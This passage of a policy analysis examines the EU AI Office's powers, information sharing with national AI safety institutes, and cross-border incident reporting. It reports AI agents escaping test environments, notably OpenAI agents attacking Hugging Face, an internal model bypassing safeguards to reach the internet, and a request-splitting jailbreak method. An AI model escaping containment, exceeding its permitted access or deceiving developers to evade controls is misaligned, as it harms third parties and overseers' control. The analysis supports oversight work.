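The Office's legal powers therefore complement the institute's agreements, which give earlier access to a model but only if the developer agrees. The Office can require access once the model is on the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is doubtful as a general statement, since the Act's definition excludes models still in research or prototyping. Before release, the Office can still ask for a voluntary test, as the British institute does.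 Signatories of the Code must also prepare a report on a model's systemic risks before they place it on the market.

### When the developer's government objects

In April 2026, British access to frontier models still seemed secure. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, confirmed that UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

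In June, Anthropic suspended two models after an order from the US government. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, the government blocked the company from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Such a restriction could exclude foreign testers as well as foreign customers.

In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The model was a new version of Mythos, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no reason for withholding it. The Indian Express reports that, in a letter published that month, the institute cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. If so, the AI Office did not have access either. Public sources are less clear about the EU's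 access to earlier Mythos models than about Britain's.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, which matches Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption. The next day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his announcement did not show whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

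Narayan was confident about future tests but warned that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The British government had lobbied for the reversal and could draw on a long relationship with Washington. The Commission has less goodwill to draw on, especially while it can fine the same companies. CAISI has also been instructed to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so American help with EU enforcement is unlikely.

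The Office's legal powers work better against a reluctant company than against a foreign government. If the US government forbade a developer to give foreigners access to a model already on sale in Europe, the developer could not obey both the US government and the Office. The Commission could fine the developer or require it to withdraw the model, but could not make it break American law. If the developer withdrew the model worldwide, the immediate risk to European users would fall, although the Office might still want documents about the period when it was on sale.

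The September request could also have caused problems under the Code. A developer that had planned to use UK AISI as its outside evaluator would have needed another at short notice, perhaps an American non-profit. The Office could ask signatories to name a second qualified evaluator in advance, preferably one in a different country.

### Models that never reach the European market

The hardest case is a powerful model that a US company uses only in its own laboratory. The Act applies to foreign developers when they place a model on the EU market, but not to research, testing or development before that point. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should also not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model, unless that use is essential for a product or service supplied to others or affects people's rights.

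| Situation | Does the Act cover the model? |
|---|---|
| A US laboratory uses the model only for its own research | Probably not |
| The developer sells the model in the United States but excludes the EU | Not while the exclusion works |
| A European company builds that excluded model into a product for the EU market | Yes, but the Commission's guidelines treat the European company as the model's provider |
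| The developer gives selected European companies early commercial access | Probably, even without a general release |
| An unreleased model does essential work in a service sold in the EU | Arguably, because the use is no longer purely internal |
| The developer later releases the model in the EU | Yes, and the Office can ask for records from its development |

The early-access case shows that a limited release can still fall under the Act. In EU product law, making something available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. If a developer gave a dangerous hacking model to a few European banks to improve their defences, the Office would have good grounds to claim authority over the model.

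Arab48 reports that Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. This makes sense for a model the developer later sells in Europe, because decisions about training and security affect the risks of the finished product. The argument is much weaker for a model the developer never intends to sell. The Commission would be supervising research in another country because the results might one day matter in Europe, and a court could easily find that the definition excludes this.

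The Office can learn something about an internal model through the products on sale. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to generate training data for its European chatbot or to judge whether the chatbot is safe. The Office could ask about that use under Article 91 if it needed the answer to assess the model behind the chatbot. It could not use the chatbot as a pretext to demand the internal model and test everything it can do.

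These legal limits matter because internal models can affect people outside the laboratory. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September an internal OpenAI model bypassed safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major encryption standards. European organisations that use those standards have reason to care what such models can do, even if they cannot buy the models.

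The directors of UK AISI wrote to the prime minister on 29 November about the use of AI to build more capable AI (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute published its *Technical primer* the same day. According to Inc. Russia, whose summary may also draw on the primer, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn about new capabilities very late. The *Technical primer* adds that faster progress could outpace their ability to measure capabilities and assess risks.

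An institute can partly fill this gap. If a developer lets UK AISI test an internal model, the institute may discover a danger months before the Office has any legal right to examine the model. If the institute is allowed to pass on even a general warning, European cybersecurity agencies could use it to prepare, and the Office could plan an evaluation for the day the model reaches the EU market.

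But an institute knows about an internal model only what the developer chooses to show it. Inc. Russia notes that much of the data behind the British warning came from the developers' own assessments. UK AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models and on openness about automated research. The standards would be more useful to other governments if they included regular notice of powerful internal models as well as planned releases.

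*'Beyond our control'* in The Business Times reports that Amodei proposed a stronger remedy in an essay of 30 November. He called for US legislation that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily. Evaluators with permanent access could observe internal use that a pre-release test would miss. But they would do little for Europe if US law prevented them from warning foreign governments.

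### Could the Office appoint an institute as its expert?

Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The implementing regulation contains further rules on their selection. The Act's own criteria do not mention nationality or exclude people who work for a public institute, but they suit the appointment of individuals better than that of a whole foreign government body.

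UK AISI has the necessary skills and a new mandate to help other countries, since Burnham announced he was opening its "capabilities and expertise" to them (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Yet if its staff tested a model for the Commission, their findings could lead to a fine. Developers might then give the institute less access before release, and Britain would lose more than the EU gained. Developers could also object to a foreign government handling material they had surrendered under EU law.

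The French institute would avoid some of these problems because France is in the EU, but it would be a poor choice for evaluating Mistral, one of France's most important AI companies. CAISI is hardly a realistic candidate. In most cases, the Commission would do better to appoint individual specialists who have left an institute or are on leave from it, with written rules about what they may report to the institute.

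Institutes can also help without taking part in a case. UK AISI has published Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, which several other institutes use. UK AISI staff could help the Office prepare a test and train people to run it. The Office could then test the developer's model on its own. The institute would not see the confidential results, and its relationship with the developer would be largely unaffected.

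### Relying on partners or building capacity

Relying on partners is attractive because the Office's safety team is small and UK AISI has years of experience with unreleased models. A partner's result can help the Office choose which model to examine first. If the Office repeated every UK AISI test, it would waste the time of the few people who can do this work, and developers would reasonably complain about answering the same questions twice.

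If the Office had relied on UK AISI for its knowledge of new American models, it would have lost that source in September, when UK AISI lost access, even without any dispute of its own with the developer or Washington. An agreement with several institutes would only partly reduce this risk, because most of them would need permission from the same few companies and, in some cases, from the US government.

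The legal powers are also much less useful if the Office needs help to use them. A developer that knows the Office has nobody to run a difficult test can offer full access at little risk. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Scientific Panel has held its first meeting. However, the panel's members cannot replace permanent staff who have secure computers and tests that are ready to run.

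The Office should therefore build its own capacity first for risks that may require it to act quickly, such as hacking and loss of control. It will need national specialists for longer on biological and chemical weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. It can borrow methods freely in every field. But before it relies on a partner's test to support a possible restriction or fine, its own staff or appointed experts should run that test at least once on a model already on the EU market, under the access conditions it would demand in a real case.

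## Sharing confidential findings across borders

An institute that tests a closed model learns things the developer would not publish, and so does the AI Office when it uses its powers. Each could help the other find dangers sooner by sharing some of what it learns. How much they can share depends on what a finding contains and who receives it.

### Five kinds of information

Suppose an institute tests whether a new model can break into the software that controls power stations. The test involves five kinds of information, listed here roughly from least to most sensitive:

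- test methods, such as the program that runs the tasks and the rules for scoring them;
- aggregate results, for example that three of the seven models tested this year completed most of the tasks;
- model-specific findings, for example that one named model completed 80 percent of them;
- trade secrets, such as the design of the filter that should have stopped the model;
- security-sensitive details, such as the prompts that got past the filter and the attack code that the model wrote.

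A report that contains all five is as sensitive as its most sensitive part. An institute can share much more if it puts the attack code and the filter design in separate annexes from the start. The order of sensitivity is only rough, though. A test method can itself be dangerous if it explains how to draw a hidden ability out of a model, and an aggregate result conceals very little about individual companies if only two or three make models of that class.

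Some findings also contain government secrets. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require "very sensitive knowledge". An institute may therefore need permission from its country's security agencies, as well as from the developer, to share the results of testing a model's weapons expertise.

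### Thurnherr's proposal

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for sharing information that would be useful to the Network's other members. Under these rules, the British and American institutes should withhold information from the Network for now if it includes sensitive proprietary information, or if a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither condition applies, they should share the information by default. If neither clearly applies but at least one is uncertain, they should decide case by case.

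The proposal is based on three benefits of sharing. When institutes agree on methods and standards, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness makes the two leading institutes more credible. Partners that have those two institutes' tools and know their research plans can add to the work instead of repeating it.

Sharing also carries risks. A developer whose secrets reach too many people may stop cooperating, and an institute without legal powers can't make it resume. Leaks could help rival states catch up or show criminals which abilities are worth pursuing. Thurnherr adds some lesser problems: sharing takes staff time, institutes that all use the same methods may overlook the same things, and a strategy is harder to correct once several partners have it.

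| Information | Category | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluation and risk management, incident definitions, testing software, lessons on running an institute | "No Brainers": share by default | Useful to other members, with little risk |
| Early safety research, capability forecasts, detailed test methods | "Gray Area": decide case by case | A leak could help people build or misuse dangerous capabilities |
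| Test results, if shared after the model's release | "Gray Area" | Depends on the level of detail; developers may object |
| Test results before release, access to unreleased models | "High Trust": not with the Network for now | Could cost the institute developers' trust and help competitors |
| Model weights, training data, detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers | "High Trust" | Could help attackers steal or copy a model |

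The proposal handles the easy cases well but is less helpful for the AI Office, because its two questions concern only the information and not who receives it. Singapore's institute can do little to a developer on the basis of a bad test result, while the Commission might use the same result to open a case. The proposal also puts all results obtained before a model's release in one category, whether a result concerns a minor fault or the model's ability to help build a weapon.

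Thurnherr accepts that the categories are too broad and need splitting, and suggests that institutes could share less detailed reports of cyberattacks. They could treat early test results the same way, sharing only the type of danger and the expected release date. Thurnherr also warns that the framework will need frequent changes because the two institutes might lose their privileged access to information. The British institute temporarily lost some of that access in 2026.

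### What Article 78 allows

When the AI Office is the one sharing, it has to follow Article 78 of the AI Act. The article covers what the Office learns about models as well as about AI systems, and the final text of the Omnibus from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves it unchanged. Its five paragraphs, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces, work as follows:

1. The Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation" must respect the confidentiality of what they learn. The article specifically protects trade secrets and source code, investigations, national security, legal proceedings and classified information.
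2. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.
3. Before disclosing certain confidential information about police, border or asylum systems, an authority must consult the national authority that supplied it and the deployer.
4. These duties do not affect rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation".
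5. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and must respect international and trade agreements. There must also be a confidentiality arrangement with that country's authorities that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

The second paragraph prevents the Office from demanding a developer's documents just because a partner, such as the UK, wants them. The Office can still share what it obtained for its own work. Because the Office has a duty to delete, an arrangement should specify when the partner must delete its copy.

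The fourth paragraph is the best support for a quick warning, although it only preserves rights that exist elsewhere. "Cross-border" might also refer only to borders between member states. Recital 167 describes the aim of the confidentiality rules as constructive cooperation between authorities "on Union and national level" and does not mention foreign ones. But a warning that contains nothing confidential does not need an exception. The Office could tell every institute in the Network that a certain kind of attack works against current models, as long as it did not reveal whose models were affected or how their safeguards worked.

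What counts as confidential therefore matters, and developers have a strong influence over it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can claim trade secrecy under the Act with little evidence, while authorities must show that disclosure is strictly necessary, a standard the Act does not define. It predicts that some companies will redact documents or refuse to hand them over. For models, this criticism is partly out of date, because the Commission can now fine a developer that withholds information. It still applies to sharing with partners, since a company that labels every page a trade secret makes each exchange slower and riskier for the Office. The Office could ask developers to justify these labels and to supply a second version of each document without the secrets.

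*High-risk AI transparency* (Söderlund, 2025) examines "qualified transparency", in which oversight bodies hold companies to account within the limits of confidentiality. Article 78 applies much the same idea to only some foreign partners.

For AI systems in the Office's remit, such as a developer's own chatbot, the Omnibus adds two rules. The Office may use the information it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it probably could not send a file abroad to help with a tax or competition case. And when it appoints outside experts to help with monitoring, it must give the relevant national authorities the information those experts obtain. A foreign partner should therefore ask who else in the EU will see its material.

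### Is an institute a "regulatory authority"?

The Act does not define "regulatory authority". Read narrowly, the term means a body with legal power over companies. UK AISI has no such power, so the Office could not send it confidential information under the fifth paragraph, even if UK AISI could keep that information secure.

The wording of other EU laws supports this reading. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, was published four months after the AI Act. The version in Springlex's *Article 63 Confidentiality* (2024) allows exchanges with "relevant authorities", which could easily include a technical institute. The AI Act instead uses the term from the EU's medical devices law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Foreign counterparts in that field are normally agencies that can keep a product off the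 market.

| Law | Who may receive confidential information abroad | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices law, 2017 | "Regulatory authorities" | A confidentiality arrangement |
| AI Act, 2024 | "Regulatory authorities" | Necessity, respect for international and trade agreements, and an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality |
| Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | "Relevant authorities" | Necessity, and an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection |

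On the broad reading, a body qualifies if it does public work in the field and can keep information confidential. UK AISI does such work and is probably as good at confidentiality as many regulators. It is part of a government department, just as the AI Office is part of a Commission department. The Commission could also make the arrangement with the British government as a whole and name the institute as the team that receives the files. Unlike the institute, the government has regulatory powers in many fields. The drafters may never have considered whether safety institutes qualify. They reused a phrase from product law, and the first institute was only a month old when Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on the Act.

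The narrow reading is more convincing. Courts tend to interpret exceptions to a general duty strictly, and a developer would have a good case if the Commission sent the developer's trade secrets to a body that is not a regulator. The Commission could try to rely on the broad reading for less sensitive material, but it would be taking a legal risk to share information it could probably share another way. It would be better for Parliament and the Council to replace "regulatory" with "relevant", as in the Cyber Resilience Act. The Office would still need a confidentiality arrangement with each partner.

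### Consent, anonymous findings and classified channels

The simplest alternative is for the developer to sign a waiver that lets the Office and an institute discuss its confidential information. The waiver should name the model and the recipients, say whether the Office may use the information in an enforcement case, and say when the recipients must delete it. However, the developer can't waive a government's interest in its own secrets or the confidentiality of another company's data.

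Competition authorities already use confidentiality waivers. Companies whose merger needs approval in several countries often let the authorities discuss their documents with each other because they want quick and consistent decisions. AI developers have less reason to sign, since they do not generally need a regulator's approval to release a model, but a waiver could spare them from answering the same questions in London and Brussels. The best time to ask for a waiver is before a model is tested, when neither side knows the result.

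Anonymous findings don't need the developer's consent if they conceal its identity and its secrets. They work well for sharing trends and lessons about test design, but are much less useful when someone has to act, because the Office can't investigate a model it can't identify. There are also so few frontier developers that the date and type of a test may be enough to identify the company.

Security-sensitive details need a different channel. The EU and the UK have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2021. It sets rules for handling secrets but does not oblige either side to share them. Recipients need security clearance and secure rooms and computers. The channel suits warnings better than enforcement, because the Commission would struggle to base a fine on evidence it could not show to the company.

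The body that supplies information should control who else receives it, whatever the channel. Under both the medical devices law and the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities that exchange information in confidence within the EU cannot pass it on without the prior agreement of the authority that supplied it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires only consultation, and only for police, border and asylum systems. The EU's rules for supervising crypto-assets are stricter than all of these. According to Springlex's *Article 10 Restrictions and permissible uses of information* (2024), the recipient may not even disclose that a request exists without the sender's express consent. The Office and the institutes should copy this rule, because a question about a particular model reveals that somebody suspects a problem with it.

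### Should institutes keep their distance from regulators?

The argument against a safety institute sharing its findings with a regulator is that developers give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily. Developers fear enforcement, so they would show the institute less if it passed its findings on. Everyone, including the regulator, would then know less about the most capable models.

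The premise about access is largely true. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker) says that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had worked voluntarily with UK AISI and CAISI on their safeguards. No law required them to take part.

Developers plausibly fear enforcement too, because the possible fines are large. But some may worry more about leaks to competitors, which an institute can prevent without cutting off regulators. Thurnherr presents the loss of developers' trust as a possibility and gives no case in which it happened. The interruption of British access in September 2026 doesn't support the argument either, because it followed a White House request and had nothing to do with fines.

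The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that developers who fear disclosure will share less. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that institutes have national security information that frontier developers lack, so a developer that withdraws from their testing can't simply buy the same test elsewhere. Signatories of the Code of Practice also need outside evaluators. A developer might well accept a small risk that one serious finding reaches Brussels, but not the routine transfer of every test log there.

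If the Office can demand the same information from a developer itself, the developer loses little when an institute shares it first. This argument is good for models on the EU market but weak for unreleased models, over which the Office's powers are doubtful. Even where the Office can demand information, it has to know what to ask for. A developer might object to an institute giving the Office a hint because that hint may be more useful than a hundred pages of documents.

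Waivers are a better reply, because they let a developer decide in advance how much risk to accept. But they fail when the danger is serious and the developer refuses to grant one. If the institute then stays silent, people outside the company can't prepare for an attack that the institute knows is possible. The institute would also lose public trust if the danger later became real.

Distance from regulators has drawbacks in ordinary times too. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found that UK AISI had built excellent technical capacity but was "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute wants a dedicated British regulator that can compel developers to provide models for testing and set conditions for their release. If Parliament created one, access to models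 would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, and most of the case for distance would disappear. The new regulator would also clearly count as a "regulatory authority" under Article 78.

In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, can use the reports. Accidents and criminal offences fall outside this protection. The scheme supports the idea that people speak more freely to a body that can't punish them, and it is a useful compromise because the regulator still learns about safety problems. Removing names would protect frontier AI developers less well than pilots, because there are only a few such developers and many thousands of pilots.

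Institutes should share routine findings about unreleased models with regulators only if the developer agrees, with an exception for grave dangers that they publish in advance. The exception could apply, for example, when a model gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or attacks on essential services, and the developer intends to release it without fixing the problem. Developers would then know what they were agreeing to, and a narrow rule would probably deter them less than case-by-case decisions.

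### A warning in each direction

Suppose UK AISI finds, three weeks before a model's release, that the model can take over hospital control systems. The institute tells the developer first and checks the result. If the developer fixes the fault and delays the launch, the institute may not need to tell anyone else immediately.

If the developer still plans to launch on time, UK AISI asks for permission to inform the AI Office. With a waiver, it can send the model's name, a summary of the result and the test conditions, and leave out the attack code. The Office can then check whether the developer's pre-release report on systemic risks mentions the problem, and start preparing its own evaluation.

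Without a waiver, the institute has to consider British law and its agreement with the developer. Article 78 does not bind the institute, because the institute does not apply the AI Act. It could send a warning that omits the model's name, or name the model under its published exception. Meanwhile, British and European cybersecurity agencies could share technical details through a classified channel so that hospitals can protect themselves.

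An institute that warns the Office should assume the developer may eventually learn what it said. In cases about a developer's own chatbot, the Omnibus keeps the Office's correspondence with the AI Board and national authorities out of the file the developer can see. It does not mention correspondence with foreign bodies, and the Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach. The Office can reduce the risk of exposing the institute's findings by using the warning only to decide what to test and basing its case on its own results.

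Suppose the AI Office learns from a mandatory incident report that attackers can bypass the safeguards of a model sold worldwide if they split a forbidden request into many innocent ones. UK AISI wants to know whether the same method works on other developers' models, but the report contains the reporting developer's trade secrets. On the narrow reading of Article 78, the Office can't share the report with UK AISI.

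The Office's best option is to ask the developer for consent. The developer has little reason to refuse, since the Office already knows about the incident and UK AISI can't fine anyone. The developer may also want UK AISI's help. While the Office waits for an answer, it can send a general warning that safeguards should check whole conversations rather than single requests. It can also write its own test for the weakness and share it, provided the test doesn't reveal how the developer's filter works. UK AISI can then run the test on any model it has access to, including the one in the report.

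The British warning is legally easier to send because Article 78 does not restrict it. But UK AISI could lose the developer's cooperation by sending it. The Office takes a smaller risk with its own sources because it has legal powers.

### The British-Canadian partnership

Britain and Canada can already share more than this. The two governments will improve their exchange of information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose intelligence agencies have worked together for decades. Neither the EU nor any member state belongs to the group.

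The partnership renews a May 2024 agreement between the two countries. It also provides for regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and test methods, and cooperation on security standards. The governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement is evidence of intent and trust but not yet of results, because it is vague about obligations and does not specify which findings will go through the Five Eyes channels.

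Britain and Canada could use an existing secure channel to share AI findings, and neither country's institute can fine a developer. The AI Office has neither advantage. Thurnherr and colleagues also advise UK AISI and the Office to consider their particular relationships with their defence agencies. These relationships may affect what either can share, even when the developer has no objection.

Four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. If these four discuss the most serious findings only among themselves, the other six, including the EU and France, could learn less and less about current dangers from the Network's meetings. Some EU member states' intelligence agencies have their own links with the UK and US, but they may receive information on condition that they do not pass it on to EU institutions.

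But most of the British-Canadian programme doesn't need a Five Eyes channel. The Cabinet Office lists regular exchanges on test methods and emerging risks separately from sensitive reporting, and the AI Office could propose the same exchanges to UK AISI now. Staff exchanges would need more care, because a British evaluator in Brussels might see files that Article 78 protects. The two bodies could begin by exchanging staff who work on test methods and have no access to open cases.

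## Handling incidents that cross borders

An AI incident may spread to other countries within hours, but authorities can take weeks to agree on how to share a test result. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen raised these cases with the Scientific Panel on 9 October. She said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had lost control of agents, which had attacked targets in Europe, Australia and the United States. Governments learned of the attacks at different times and from different sources, sometimes the press.

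### Serious incidents and similar events

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
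- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticised. For example, it is unclear whether stolen source code counts as serious harm to property.

A near miss could have caused such harm but did not, for example because an engineer stopped an agent in time. A cybersecurity breach is unauthorised access to a computer system, whether or not AI was involved. Under the Act, it is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms. A dangerous test result, such as a model completing a simulated attack in an isolated network, shows what the model could do but harms nobody.

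One event can pass through several of these categories. If a model finds a way out of its test environment, the developer has a dangerous test result. If the model then reaches the internet but does nothing harmful there, the event is a near miss. If it enters another company's systems, the event is a breach, and whether it is also a serious incident depends on the damage. Developers, victims and authorities may therefore describe the same event differently because they learned of it at different stages.

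### Who must report, and how quickly

Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. They must report this information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days and does not cover near misses or dangerous test results.

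The Code of Practice sets deadlines for its signatories. The table compares them with those in other laws that might apply to the same event.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay | None specified |
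| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Signatory to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | At least every 4 weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the national market surveillance authority | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | A complete report if the first was incomplete |
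| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None specified |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer to the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | None specified |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2), Article 23 | Covered organisation to its national cyber response team or authority | Significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller notification | Final report one month after the notification |
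| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (since September 2026) | Manufacturer of a digital product to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller notification | Final report 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the notification of an incident |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the data to its data protection authority | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Missing information in stages |

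In July 2025, only the EU and China had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). American states have since introduced it too, but with different criteria for what must be reported. California's "critical safety incident" covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In California, a developer may therefore have to report behaviour that has harmed nobody. Conversely, a large breach of fundamental rights could be reportable in Europe but not in California.

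New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than the European rules for most incidents, but the Code allows only two days for attacks on critical infrastructure. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes New York's deadline as more demanding, which is wrong for these attacks.

The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches matters for rogue agents, because the Act's four harms do not mention such breaches. A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that it has to report an intrusion only if one of those harms results.

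Cybersecurity and data protection laws mostly place the duty to report on the organisation that was attacked, while the AI laws place it on the developer. After an attack by a rogue agent, the victim may tell its cyber authority about the damage while the developer tells the AI Office about the cause. The two reports have different deadlines and may not refer to each other. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 deals with overlapping duties under EU law. That guidance covers high-risk systems, though, not the models covered by Article 55.

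The Commission has published a reporting template for those models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make developers somewhat more willing to report early, although a report can still lead the Office to discover that the developer breached another duty.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had disabled the usual safeguards to see how far the models could go. In July, about 700 agents running on these models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, entering its internal systems and downloading private code.

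Metz and Stone describe the first warning, and Constantin (2026) describes the second in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The dates of the attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune's coverage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models in the test reached the open internet | An internal OpenAI team |
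| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised another alert, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | No record that OpenAI's staff knew |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely attackers | OpenAI |
| Late July | OpenAI informed the Commission and then the public | EU officials, then everyone |
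| 26 August | OpenAI published its full account | The public, including about the earlier warnings |

The AI Office had the clearest claim to a report. The Code's five-day period begins when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which suggests a deadline of 25 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public. OpenAI probably met the deadline, but the official did not say which day it informed the Commission.

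California law may also have required OpenAI to report the incident. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions during a test of hacking skill, which was not designed to provoke that behaviour. It is open to argument whether this amounted to deception and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it did both, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. New York's law was not yet in force.

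Hugging Face might have had reporting duties of its own. If the agents accessed personal data of people in the EU, it may have had to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours. If it provides a digital service that NIS2 covers, it may also have had to send a national cyber authority an early warning within 24 hours. No law required anyone to report the incident to UK AISI, CAISI or any other institute in the Network, although these were the bodies best able to check whether other developers' models would behave the same way.

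### Whether the Act covers escapes from testing

According to Metz and Stone, an unreleased model carried out most of the attack, together with GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model because the Act excludes research.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denies that this leaves Europeans unprotected. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he says the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a narrower position than Regnier, saying that the Commission will not apply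 the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

Article 55(1)(b) gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. But this duty applies only to a "general-purpose AI model", and a model still in research does not meet that definition. The argument is therefore good for a released model that the developer continues to test, and much weaker for one it has never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future incidents. An attack by an unreleased model acting alone would be the obvious test of whether the duty to report applies.

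The Commission's narrower position also has a practical weakness, because if the rules begin to apply only when a model escapes and affects the market, the Office has no right to a report while there is still time to prevent harm. Escapes are no longer rare enough to treat this problem as theoretical. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google, too, disclosed in September that one of its models had accessed three companies' systems during a security test.

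### What a shared procedure would have changed

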